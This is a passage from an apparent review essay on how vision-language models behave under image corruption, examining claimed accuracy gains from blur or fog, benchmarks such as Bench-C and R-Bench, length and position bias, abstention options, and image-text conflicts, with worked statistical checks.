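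Most of VQ-TTT's gains are small, and simply corrupting the images worked as well or better on MathVista. LLaVA-1.6 scored 30.7% with fog, compared with 27.5% with VQ-TTT, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.4% with motion blur, the same as with VQ-TTT.

The MME results depend on the baseline. LLaVA-1.5's clean cognition score is 316 in this comparison but 358 in the main results, with no explanation for the difference. With the main-results baselines, VQ-TTT lowers the cognition score by 50 points instead of 9 and raises the perception score by 2 points instead of 12.

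Xing and colleagues claim in their introduction that VQ-TTT raises robustness scores by up to 8.6%. In the comparison, the figure 8.6 appears only as the number of points LLaVA-1.5 loses on MME cognition. The baselines are scores on clean pictures, and the paper gives no VQ-TTT results for corrupted ones. At most, the comparison shows that tuning can slightly improve some answers about clean pictures.

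### How many answers lie behind a gain

Xing and colleagues publish no error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard errors of benchmark scores and, when comparing two models, calculating the difference question by question. The same method can compare one model's results on clean and corrupted pictures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, where a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

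The formula for the standard error of a drop, given earlier for VLM-RobustBench, has a convenient approximation in whole questions. If a corruption produces m more right answers overall, and c answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then

gain / standard error ≈ m / √c.

The paper doesn't report the number of changed answers, c, but we can calculate how small c would have to be for each gain to exceed two standard errors. The MathVista scores are consistent with a test of 1,000 questions, and the ScienceQA scores are consistent with a test of 2,017 questions with pictures.

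| Model, benchmark and corruption | Extra right answers | Gain exceeds two standard errors if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, MathVista, fog | 42 of 1,000 | 441 |
| LLaVA-1.6, MathVista, noise | 33 of 1,000 | 272 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MathVista, fog | 15 of 1,000 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6, ScienceQA, noise | 18 of 2,017 | 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA, noise | 15 of 2,017 | 56 |

The gain for LLaVA-1.6 under fog probably passes this test. Even if its right answers with and without fog overlapped only by chance, about 409 answers would have changed, which is still below 441. The other gains are less certain. In VLM-RobustBench, 2.9% of MMBench answers changed under mild corruption and 8.1% under strong corruption. At those rates, 58 to 163 answers would change across ScienceQA's 2,017 questions. That whole range is too high for LLaVA-1.5's gain to pass the test, and most of it is too high for LLaVA-1.6's.

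The gains in individual subjects are based on even fewer questions. Phi-3.5-Vision's score for logical reasoning rose from 13.5% to 18.9% under snow corruption, an increase of more than a third. These percentages are consistent with an increase from five to seven correct answers out of 37.

VQ-TTT raises the number of correct ScienceQA answers by 12 for each model, a gain that would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than 36 answers changed. Its 2.7-point gain for LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of questions scored. On the commonly used 900-question validation set, that gain would be about 24 questions.

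### Choosing the best result afterwards

The three main models, four percentage-scored benchmarks and five corruptions give 60 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 16 of them, stayed the same in three and fell in 41. Even if no corruption had any effect, chance alone would produce a gain of more than two standard errors in one or two of the 60.

Picking the best corruption makes the problem worse. If five corruptions have no effect, but their scores vary independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Xing and colleagues partly avoid this by averaging over the corruptions, but they choose which averages to mention. Their examples are LLaVA-1.5's gain of 1.08 points on MathVista and LLaVA-1.6's gain of 0.35 on ScienceQA, while LLaVA-1.5's average on the ScienceQA picture questions fell by 0.29.

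The choice didn't always favour their argument, since LLaVA-1.6's average gain on MathVista, 1.5 points, is larger than the gain in either example. Still, nothing in the paper suggests they predicted which tasks would benefit. They also don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing VQ-TTT's settings. One remedy would be to select a model's best corruption on half of the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

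LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MathVista rises under all five corruptions. As with the averages in VLM-RobustBench, these gains are all measured against one clean run, so they are weaker evidence than five independent gains. That run may have scored about a point too low, which would inflate all five.

*Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports another weakness of ScienceQA as a test of picture quality: a text-only model can solve more than half of its questions. Xing and colleagues don't give a no-image baseline, which would help show how much the models used the ScienceQA pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, includes such a baseline.

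The 42 extra right answers for LLaVA-1.6 under fog are therefore the best evidence for the paradox. Even if that gain is real, it may not come from better perception. The model answered nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong with clean images, so any change in how it guesses could turn many wrong answers into right ones.

### Bench-C and its unstable questions

Bench-C, a 2025 benchmark revised in 2026, can be used to examine such gains more closely. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 95 corrupted versions that cover 19 types of corruption at five severities. Its makers tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, and recorded their answers and the probabilities for all the options.

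Bench-C favours questions whose answers vary across models and corruptions, so it is not a random sample of the roughly 4,000 candidates drawn from six existing benchmarks. Most of those candidates scored close to zero on the measure of variation used to select questions.

It also favours variety. The selection adds questions one at a time and scores each candidate partly by its distance from those already chosen:

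distance = 2 − cos(picture, average picture) − cos(text, average text).

Each cosine compares the candidate's vector with the average vector of the chosen questions. A candidate with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a distance of 0.3. One with cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 gets a distance of 1.3, so it adds more variety.

This selection makes Bench-C useful for studying how answers change but not for estimating how often they change in general. Bench-C contains about 21% of its candidate questions, and on average 16.9% of its answers change between right and wrong. If answers to the other 79% never changed, the rate across all candidates would be only 3.6%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than that, but still far below 16.9%.

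### Few gains, none clearly beyond chance

The visual-quality paradox should be easy to find in a collection of unstable questions. At the lowest severity, accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations of 13 models and 19 corruptions. Every model had at least one gain except Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, Kimi-VL and Phi-4.

The largest gain was 1.3 points, for Falcon2-VLM under a mild change in brightness. Bench-C reports how many answers changed, so we can calculate the standard error of the gain, which Xing and colleagues' results don't allow. Falcon2-VLM changed 40 answers from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. The net gain is 11 questions, which is 11 / √69 = 1.3 standard errors.

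The other 27 gains are smaller when measured this way. Idefics3, for example, gained 25 right answers under spatter and lost 19, a net gain of 6, or 0.9 standard errors. None of the 28 gains reaches two standard errors, even though they are the most favourable results from 247 attempts.

That doesn't refute the gain for LLaVA-1.6 on MathVista, because Bench-C uses other models and questions. But it suggests that unstable answers would produce small improvements of about this size under mild corruption. Spatter accounts for five of the 28 gains, more than any other corruption. Bench-C suggests that spatter's random spots may hide distracting texture, but the gains are so close to zero that they may not need an explanation.

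### Confidence behind the answers

Accuracy measures only whether the chosen option is right. Bench-C therefore adds the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which uses the whole distribution over the answer options. RAS combines two changes between the clean and the corrupted image.

The entropy shift, ΔS, measures whether the model spreads its probability over more options. A positive shift means the model has become less certain. The confidence-correctness shift, ΔC, measures whether the model's confidence has become a less reliable sign that its answer is right. It rises when the model becomes less confident in a right answer or more confident in a wrong one.

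In an invented example where the umbrella is the right answer, both measures can be kept simple. The entropy is divided by ln 4, so it runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for four equally likely options. The gap between confidence and correctness is 1 minus the probability of the chosen option if that option is right, and the probability itself if it is wrong.

| Picture | Phone | Umbrella | Bag | Cup | Entropy | Gap |
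|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Mild blur | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Strong blur | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Under mild blur, the model still correctly chooses the umbrella, so its accuracy doesn't change. But it is less certain and less confident in the correct answer, with a ΔS of +0.12 and a ΔC of +0.20. Bench-C calls this pattern "degraded". Under strong blur, the model chooses the phone with more confidence than it previously had in the umbrella. ΔS is −0.16 and ΔC is +0.30, a pattern Bench-C calls "overconfident".

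RAS combines the two shifts into one number. It is negative when corruption damages the distribution overall, and its lowest values occur in overconfident cases. It is positive when, for example, a change in brightness makes a model both more certain and better calibrated, a pattern classed as "stable". A model that becomes less certain but better calibrated is classed as "hesitant".

Models can rank differently on RAS than on accuracy. Falcon2-VLM lost less accuracy under corruption than mPLUG-Owl3 but did worse on RAS. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest RAS, meaning that corruption disturbed its answer probabilities the most.

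In all 28 cases where mild corruption raised accuracy, the average RAS was negative. The Bench-C paper concludes that such gains are often illusory. It classes 11 of the 28 cases as degraded, nine as overconfident, three as hesitant and five as stable. The stable cases complicate this conclusion. For SAIL-VL under mild fog, both average shifts improved slightly, yet the average RAS was −0.016. The score evidently gives some harmful changes more weight than they have in the averages of its two components, so a negative RAS alone doesn't show that a gain was accidental. The small number of changed answers is stronger evidence that the gains were accidental.

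The Bench-C paper also reports that RAS is more sensitive than accuracy to a one-level increase in severity. This is expected of any measure based on probabilities, because probabilities can shift slightly while accuracy changes only when an answer does. This sensitivity makes RAS useful for detecting small changes but doesn't establish that it weights them correctly.

Comparing the text of the answers wouldn't add this information. If a model replies with a letter, any wrong letter has roughly the same similarity, c, to the right one. The average similarity is then

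(1 − c) × accuracy + c,

which ranks models exactly as accuracy does. With c = 0.2, an accuracy of 50% becomes an average similarity of 60%.

### Support can weaken before an answer changes

A study of yes/no questions supports the idea that a stable answer can hide a loss of evidence. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a picture contains a certain object. They measured a model's preference for "yes" as

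log p(yes) − log p(no).

A margin of 2 means that "yes" is about seven times as likely as "no", and 0 means that they are equally likely. On questions where the right answer was "yes", removing or covering more of the visual evidence shrank this margin but often left it above zero. In those cases the model still answered "yes", so its accuracy did not fall.

Lan and colleagues also found small gains of the kind Xing and colleagues describe. When Lan's team randomly deleted a quarter of the visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher on POPE. Deleting three-quarters lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 by only about 3%. Redundancy may explain this, since the encoder has already mixed information between patches, and a deleted token's content may survive in its neighbours. But accuracy also fell less than the damage would suggest when they covered parts of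 the picture or mixed it with noise before the encoder had mixed anything.

Requiring a definite answer can hide a model's uncertainty. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option and mixed each picture with random noise, leaving 25% of the picture's original strength. Qwen3-VL-32B then chose "unknown" on 81% of questions, compared with 1% on normal pictures, and Gemma-3-12B chose it on 78%, compared with 3%. LLaVA-1.5 never chose it. Without the "unknown" option, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B would have had to answer "yes" or "no" to those questions, and some of their answers would have been right by luck.

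### Two gains for every five losses

Answering a clean and a corrupted version of the same question has four possible outcomes. Bench-C's average results, as percentages of all answers, are as follows.

| | Corrupted: right | Corrupted: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: right | 39.91 | 12.04 | 51.95 |
| Clean: wrong | 4.82 | 43.23 | 48.05 |
| Total | 44.73 | 55.27 | 100.00 |

Image corruption lowers accuracy from 51.95% to 44.73%. It spoils 23% of the answers that were right on the clean images and corrects 10% of those that were wrong, which is about two corrected answers for every five spoiled.

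Guessing could produce both figures. Suppose every question has four options and the corruption sometimes makes a model pick one at random. A random pick turns a wrong answer into a right one 25% of the time, and a right answer into a wrong one 75% of the time. If the model guessed on 40% of the questions it had got wrong and 31% of those it had got right, 10% of the wrong answers would become right and 23% of the right answers would become wrong, as in the table. Real models probably don't choose every option equally often when they guess, but the calculation shows that this many wrong answers can become right even if no picture becomes clearer to the model.

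Bench-C also tracks each question across the severities. A correction is transient if the answer later becomes wrong again, and persistent if it stays right. Persistent corrections usually came with a better match between confidence and correctness and, for several models, more certainty. Transient corrections often came with no increase in certainty. One could read the persistent corrections as a sign that some corruptions really help a model recognize what is in the image.

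Selection bias is another possible explanation. Suppose the right answer is the phone, which is listed first, but the clean picture favours the umbrella by 0.8 logits. The model also has a bias of 0.5 logits toward the first option, so the umbrella wins by 0.3. If blur halves the picture's influence to 0.4, the phone wins by 0.1, and stronger blur widens its lead. The answer stays correct and the model's confidence in it grows, but only because blur has weakened the misleading evidence and let the bias toward the first option decide the answer.

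Bench-C keeps the options in the same order throughout, so it can't distinguish a preference for the first option from a real improvement in perception. This is an inference from its design, and Bench-C doesn't report how many corrections come from such a preference. Repeating the corrected questions with the options rotated would help to separate the two explanations. If the model still chose the phone when it was listed last, a preference for the first option couldn't explain the gain.

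## What models rely on when the image is blurred

A blurred image gives a model less evidence, so its preference for certain answer options may determine more of its answers. Testing this requires changing both the image and the options in the same experiment. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) did this for length bias, the preference for longer options, in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*.

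### One question at four lengths

The questions come from the hard part of the benchmark in Atabuzzaman's earlier study of letter and position preferences. They cover birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. GPT-4o rewrote the options in four ways:

- **Equal long:** all four options are detailed.
- **Equal short:** all four are about half as long and mention two or three visible features.
- **Short correct:** the right answer is short and the distractors are long.
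- **Long correct:** the right answer is long and the distractors are short.

As before, each question comes with and without class names in the options. The total of 5,976 questions matches 687 classes × 2 naming versions × 4 lengths, plus 480 easy questions about dogs. The right answer keeps the same letter and position at all four lengths, so position bias can't explain a difference between lengths.

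The main measure is a model's accuracy on long-correct questions minus its accuracy on short-correct ones. On clear pictures of birds, without names, this gap was 87.9 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got 96.8% of the long-correct questions right and 8.9% of the short-correct ones. The gap was 66.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 47.7 for GPT-4o, 37.7 for Qwen3-VL-30B and 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Length bias, like letter bias, shows up mainly on hard questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 86.7% of the equal-long food questions right, and its gap there was only 13.5 points. On the easy dog questions, it and InternVL2.5-8B scored 100% at every length.

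A longer description also contains more features to compare with the picture, so some of the gap may not be bias. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried to rule this out by starting with options that were only class names, then adding a description to either the distractors or the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on birds fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the distractors had descriptions and rose to 93.2% when the right answer did. They attribute the difference entirely to length, but the added descriptions also contain visual information. Padding the options with words that describe nothing visible would be a better control.

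### The gap on blurred pictures

The blur experiment tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on images of birds and dogs, using a Gaussian blur of σ = 12 pixels. That is twice the σ of the strongest Gaussian blur in yamle's version of the ImageNet-C settings. This blur leaves half the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels, and about 6% in one that repeats every 32 pixels. In a photograph a few hundred pixels wide, a bird's outline and main colours may survive, but the markings on its head probably won't.

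When the options were equally long, blurring the images lowered accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points across both models, both kinds of animal and both naming versions. In the version without names, Qwen's accuracy on birds fell from 64.9% to 35.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

The next table gives accuracy on clear and blurred images when the right answer differs in length from the distractors. The gaps and their changes are calculated from the published accuracies.

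| Questions | Model | Short correct, % | Long correct, % | Gap, points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | Qwen | 26.6 → 11.7 | 93.4 → 83.7 | 66.8 → 72.0 | +5.2 |
| Birds, no names | InternVL | 37.8 → 21.9 | 88.3 → 74.3 | 50.5 → 52.4 | +1.9 |
| Dogs, no names | Qwen | 33.2 → 14.5 | 90.8 → 82.7 | 57.7 → 68.2 | +10.5 |
| Dogs, no names | InternVL | 38.2 → 26.2 | 79.7 → 76.7 | 41.5 → 50.5 | +9.0 |
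| Birds, names | Qwen | 50.7 → 16.0 | 93.9 → 85.7 | 43.2 → 69.7 | +26.5 |
| Birds, names | InternVL | 39.2 → 18.2 | 88.3 → 80.1 | 49.1 → 61.9 | +12.8 |
| Dogs, names | Qwen | 58.8 → 16.5 | 93.3 → 80.5 | 34.5 → 64.0 | +29.5 |
| Dogs, names | InternVL | 43.7 → 18.0 | 79.3 → 76.7 | 35.7 → 58.7 | +23.0 |

The gap widens in all eight comparisons, by 1.9 to 29.5 points. The 1.9-point increase could easily be chance. It is calculated from four bird scores, each based on 1,000 answers, so its standard error is about 2.6 points if the scores are independent. The standard error may be larger because the 1,000 answers use only 200 sets of options, each with five pictures.

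The increase is largest when the options include names. On clear pictures, names reduce Qwen's gap on birds from 66.8 to 43.2 points, presumably because the model recognises some species and can match them to the names. Under blur, the gap is about 70 points with or without names, probably because the model can't recognise the birds.

The widening gap also suggests that the extra visual information in long options isn't its main cause. If models chose long options because they could check more details against the picture, blur should have led them to choose those options less often. Instead, they still chose long options most of the time.

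Option length can also greatly distort a measured accuracy drop. On dogs without names, the same blur lowers InternVL's accuracy by 25.0 points when all options are long, by 12.0 when only the right answer is short, and by 3.0 when only the right answer is long. If the right answers in a benchmark were usually the longest, InternVL would seem to lose little accuracy from a blur that removes most of its ability to tell breeds apart, because successful guesses would hide the loss of evidence, as in the guessing model described earlier. The drop is small for a different reason when only the right answer is short. Length bias had already made the model miss many of those questions on clear pictures.

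The experiment tested only one type of corruption at one strength, on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from around the start of 2025. It can't show whether the gap grows steadily with severity, or whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's smaller gap on clear pictures would stay small under blur.

### Does the preference itself get stronger?

Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that blur intensifies length bias. This could mean that the model chooses more answers by length, or that its preference for long options becomes stronger. The wider gap supports the first reading, but the gap could widen even if the preference stayed equally strong.

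Qwen's results on birds without names show this most clearly. On clear pictures, its odds of being right are 93.4 to 6.6 when the right answer is long and 26.6 to 73.4 when it is short, which makes the odds 39 times as high for long answers. The ratio is also 39 on blurred pictures. By this measure, blurring didn't change the effect of length, and the gap in percentage points grew only because the picture contributed less.

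On dogs with names, the same ratio roughly doubles for Qwen, from 10 to 21. Even that doesn't require a stronger preference. Suppose a clear picture settles half of the questions whatever the option lengths, and Qwen answers the other half exactly as it does under blur. Its accuracy on clear pictures would then be

- short correct: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 16.5% = 58.3%;
- long correct: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80.5% = 90.3%.

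The actual figures are 58.8% and 93.3%. The calculation is less accurate for equally long options, giving 68% when the actual figure is 76%. Weak evidence from a picture can probably settle a question when the options have the same length, but not when length favours a distractor.

A more direct test would remove the right answer and offer two equally wrong descriptions, one long and one short, at several levels of blur. If the model chose the long one more often as blur increased, the preference for long answers would itself be growing.

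### Reading the answer layer by layer

To find where length bias arises, Atabuzzaman and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen on 200 short-correct bird questions. At each layer, this gave probabilities for the four option letters, from which they calculated

Δ = P(longest distractor) − P(short right answer).

On clear pictures, the average Δ was close to zero in the early layers and stayed positive from layer 14 onward. In the median case, the leading answer stopped changing at layer 24. Qwen got 144 of the 200 questions wrong. In the late layers of those cases, the right answer's probability fell to 0.10, while the average probability of a long distractor rose to 0.31.

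When the pictures for these wrongly answered questions were blurred, the median layer at which the long distractors took a lasting lead fell from 19 to 11. Since only the picture changed, the loss of visual detail must have caused the shift.

The wider conclusion, that the early layers contain enough visual evidence for the right answer and the late layers suppress it, is much less certain. Both kinds of option start near 0.25, as expected if the early layers did not yet favour any answer. Selecting cases that ended in a mistake also guarantees that a distractor finishes ahead. The same earlier crossing would occur if the layers added up evidence from the picture and a constant preference for length, with no suppression.

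Atabuzzaman and colleagues built a correction from the early layers. On short-correct questions, it replaces the final answer with the early layers' choice if that choice is clearly shorter. This raised Qwen's accuracy on birds without names from 26.6% to 48.4%, fixing 30% of the wrong answers. Across both models, both animals and both naming versions, the correction fixed 24% of wrong answers on average, with a range of 13% to 37%. Replacing the early layers' choice with one of the four options picked at random would fix about 25%. The early layers may therefore seem unbiased mainly because they contain little usable information about the answer. The correction also requires knowing in advance whether the right answer is short or long, so nobody could use it in practice.

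Copying internal vectors from one run to another would be a stronger causal test. An experimenter could run the model on a blurred picture, replace the vectors at one layer with those from the clear picture, and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this at each layer would show at which layers the visual evidence still affects the answer.

### Attempts to reduce length bias

The other corrections can be applied without knowing which answer is right, and two of them change how options are scored. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) subtracts an option's log-probability without the picture from its log-probability with the picture, which penalises options to which the model gives a high probability whatever the picture shows. Length normalisation is meant to adjust an option's score for its number of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes.

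The remaining methods change the task. In one, the model is given GPT-4o's written description of the picture. In another, it answers yes or no for each option separately, and in a third, it has to reject three options. The table gives Qwen's results on clear pictures of birds without names.

| Method | Short correct, % | Long correct, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 93.4 | 66.8 |
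| GPT-4o description | 48.5 | 70.8 | 22.3 |
| PMI | 46.5 | 74.5 | 28.0 |
| Full length normalisation | 41.9 | 85.8 | 43.9 |
| Rejecting three options | 31.4 | 81.8 | 50.4 |
| Separate yes/no questions | 62.8 | 45.7 | −17.1 |

PMI more than halves the gap between the two accuracies, which seems a better result than Atabuzzaman and colleagues suggest. They judge it a poor solution because it hardly changes the average of the two, but the bias had inflated accuracy when the right answer was long, so a successful correction should lower that accuracy. Separate yes/no questions overcorrect, leaving Qwen more accurate when the right answer is short.

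The length normalisation results don't fit the published formula, which divides an option's log-probability by its length. Log-probabilities are negative, so this brings a long option's score closer to zero and makes the option more likely to be chosen. Accuracy on questions whose correct option is short should therefore fall as the normalisation gets stronger, but it rises in the published results.

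Nobody tested these methods on the blurred pictures. GPT-4o's description would probably be less useful there, because GPT-4o would be describing the bird from the same blurred picture.

### Choosing "None of the above"

A multiple-choice test normally forces a model to guess when it can't see enough to answer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues added a fifth option, "None of the above", and kept the right answer in the list. On blurred pictures, InternVL chose the new option 85 to 97% of the time, while Qwen reportedly chose it 5 to 10%. The table shows how adding this option affected accuracy on bird questions when the descriptions were equally long and didn't name the birds.

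| Pictures and options | Qwen, % | InternVL, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, four options | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| Clear, "None of the above" added | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Blurred, four options | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| Blurred, "None of the above" added | 25.2 | 2.3 |

Qwen's stated rate of choosing "None of the above" doesn't fully explain its scores. On long-correct bird questions with names, adding this fifth option to the blurred test lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 60.8%. If Qwen had chosen the option at most 10% of the time and otherwise answered as before, its accuracy would have fallen by no more than 10 points. Either Qwen chose the option more often in that condition, or adding it also changed Qwen's choices among the other four.

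Neither model reliably chose "None of the above" when it was correct. In another test, Atabuzzaman and colleagues used clear pictures and removed the right answer from the options. On bird questions with equally long options and no names, InternVL chose "None of the above" 17.7% of the time and Qwen 3.2%. Both chose it every time on easy dog questions, so they could follow the format. On hard questions, a similar species may match a clear picture well enough to seem right, whereas InternVL may choose "None of the above" on a blurred picture because no description matches the visible details.

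Whether InternVL's choice is a mistake depends on what "None of the above" means. Taken literally, it is false when the right answer is listed, even if nobody could identify that answer from the picture. Atabuzzaman and colleagues treat choosing it as unnecessary abstention when the picture is clear but as appropriate when it is blurred, in effect reading it as "I can't tell". An option such as "The picture is too unclear to tell" would remove the ambiguity. The "unknown" option in Lan and colleagues' study was closer to that wording.

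Even with a clearer option, the best choice depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer when

p > c / (1 + c).

InternVL was right on 32.1% of the blurred questions in the table when it had to answer. With c = 1/3, the penalty that makes random guessing among four options score zero on average, the threshold is 25%, so answering is worthwhile. Raising c to 1 raises the threshold to 50%, which makes abstaining better. Plain accuracy sets c to 0, so it always rewards guessing and would rank Qwen far above InternVL here.

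*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on 12 benchmarks at seven levels of increasing blur. Even when outlines were unrecognisable, the models often kept the same answer and did not consistently abstain or call the picture unreadable. On RePOPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% overall, but was 93.3% on the questions that got the same answer at every blur level.

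The models may have used the clear pictures even though those answers stayed the same under blur. If strong blur made a model answer "no" to everything, every correct "no" on a clear picture would count as a stable, correct answer. Counting "yes" and "no" answers separately at each blur level would show whether this happened.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses a finer scale. It increases noise or blur in steps from 0 (a clean image) to 14 (a black image), and its prompts include an instruction about abstaining. Because the scale ends with a black image, the study can distinguish between models abstaining when the image provides partial evidence and when it provides none.

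### When a passage contradicts the picture

Blur can also increase the influence of other text in the prompt. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, for example a picture of a blue sky and a passage that described the sky as grey. They used 2,765 of these conflicts, based on document scans from DocVQA, photographs from VQAv2 and everyday scenes from RealworldQA.

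They blurred the pictures at six levels, from σ = 0 to 32 pixels, and replaced between none and all of the words in the passages. They measured the preference of four models with 3 billion parameters or more as

s = log [P(text's answer) / P(picture's answer)],

using the average log-probability per token so that longer answers wouldn't lose out. A positive s favours the passage. Blurring the picture moved preferences towards the passage, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the picture.

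On clean DocVQA pages, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the picture's answer, but a blur of σ = 2 made it prefer the passage's. This blur is stronger than it sounds because Barua and colleagues first shrank the pages to about the size of the VQAv2 photographs, reducing the average number of pixels by a factor of about 15. Each side became about a quarter as long, so σ = 2 on the small page corresponds to nearly 8 pixels on the original scan, which would badly degrade small print.

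To explain the shifts, they compared the models with an observer that combines evidence by Bayes' rule. If the passage and picture provide independent evidence once the answer is known, their contributions to the log-odds add up. The fitted version gives each source its own weight:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀.

The prior, π₀, is the model's preference when it receives only the question. The text evidence, e_T, is the change in that preference when the model also receives the passage, and e_V is the change when it receives the picture instead of the passage. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every example in a dataset, while blur changes e_V.

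For Qwen3.5-4B on DocVQA, the weights are about 0.54 for text and 0.82 for the picture. In an invented example with e_T = 3, e_V = −4 and π₀ = 0.2, s is 1.62 − 3.28 + 0.2 = −1.46, which gives the passage's answer a probability of 19%. If blur weakens e_V to −1 and the weights stay the same, s becomes 1.0 and the probability rises to 73%, so the model switches to the passage's answer.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict new cases where both were. The equation explained 80 to 86% of the variance in s (R²) for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed whichever source was stronger on its own did much worse, lowering R² by 0.22 to 0.35. When the researchers covered pixels or made the passages vaguer, the original weights worked almost as well as weights refitted for those changes.

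A model can prefer the passage's answer without giving text too much weight. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted pictures more heavily than passages on all three datasets, but they could still follow the passage because it stated its answer directly and provided stronger evidence.

The same reasoning suggests that a constant length preference can decide more answers under blur. Relying on a passage when the picture is poor can be sensible because the passage may contain real information, whereas an option's length is informative only if the test's writers made right answers longer. Adding a length term to the equation and fitting it at several levels of blur would show whether the preference stays constant.

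Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, studied conflicts between images and text. In the arithmetic tests, the picture showed the text of one problem and the prompt contained another. In 229 chart questions, a written report gave a different figure from the chart. Light corruption only blurred the image, moderate corruption added noise to the blur, and heavy corruption also reduced contrast.

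All six open models in the main analysis favoured the text more when the image was corrupted. On charts, the median shift from clean to heavily corrupted images was 2.0 to 7.4, measured in average log-probability per token. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it was at most 0.9 and close to zero for four models. A model that already favours the text on clean images is less likely to change its answer, so a small shift doesn't prove that it can still read the image.

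Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also followed the report more often on chart questions, with the large shift coming at moderate and heavy blur. Under light blur, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched one source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%.

Damaging the chart affected all six open models more than damaging the report did. On arithmetic, damaged text had the larger effect on five of the six. This contrast remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each corruption lowered accuracy when the model had only the damaged source, and also when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. They acknowledge that the report is easier to use because it states its number outright, while the chart requires more interpretation. They also required a single answer and did not test whether models could detect the conflict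 or would abstain if allowed.

### Letter and position bias at different severities

No study appears to have directly tested letter or position bias at several severities of an ordinary corruption. DistortBench, by Goyal and colleagues, comes close, but its questions are about the corruption itself, and it reports position preferences for each model rather than for each severity.

Barua and colleagues collected more suitable data to check their main measure. They turned 100 conflicts from each dataset into two-option questions, let the models reason before answering, and asked every question twice with the labels swapped. They did this for all 36 combinations of image blur and text noise. The models gave the same answer both times in 75 to 80% of pairs.

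In the remaining 20 to 25%, the choice changed with the labels. This could be due to letter or position bias, or to inconsistent reasoning when the evidence is balanced. The published rates combine all levels of blur, so they don't show whether swapping the labels has more effect when the image is blurrier.

Splitting the existing answers by blur level would be a useful first step. Random guessing, like bias, would make more answers change under strong blur, but bias would lead the model to choose one label in most of the changed pairs. The passages would also have to be scrambled, since a clear passage can determine the answer however blurred the picture is.

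## Realistic corruption and attempts to make models withstand it: R-Bench

Most of the tests described so far used software to corrupt finished photographs. Real pictures can also be degraded earlier, when a scene is too dark or something covers part of the lens. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to cover every stage from the scene to the model. A journal version followed in 2025, according to the reference list of *RoboStressBench* (2026), a related benchmark for robots. Other teams have since used R-Bench to test methods for making models more robust.

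### From the scene to the model

Li and colleagues divide the route an image takes into seven steps, which together include 33 corruptions. Eight of these corruptions come from the first two steps, the scene and the camera. To produce those eight, the team drove a wheeled robot with a camera through places such as streets and garages, took a good picture, then changed the conditions and photographed the same view again. They used software to produce the corruptions in the other five steps, which range from electronic noise to clumsy editing.

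The benchmark has 495 multiple-choice questions, 495 questions with short free-text answers and 495 captioning tasks. Each comes with a clean picture and one corrupted version. One of OpenAI's GPT models scores the free-text answers and captions from 0 to 1 for completeness, precision and relevance.

Three severity levels are based on what people notice. At the low level, people can see that the picture has changed. At the middle level, the content looks different but people still understand it. At the high level, the damage can mislead them, for example about the number of people in the picture.

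Each question appears at only one corruption level, so a model may do worse at the high level than at the low one because of the corruption or because the high-level questions are harder.

### Absolute and relative robustness

Absolute robustness is a model's score on the corrupted pictures. Relative robustness also uses the clean ones:

relative robustness = score(clean answer, reference) × score(corrupted answer, clean answer).

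The second factor compares the model's two answers with each other. The first factor prevents the model from getting credit for giving the same wrong answer twice.

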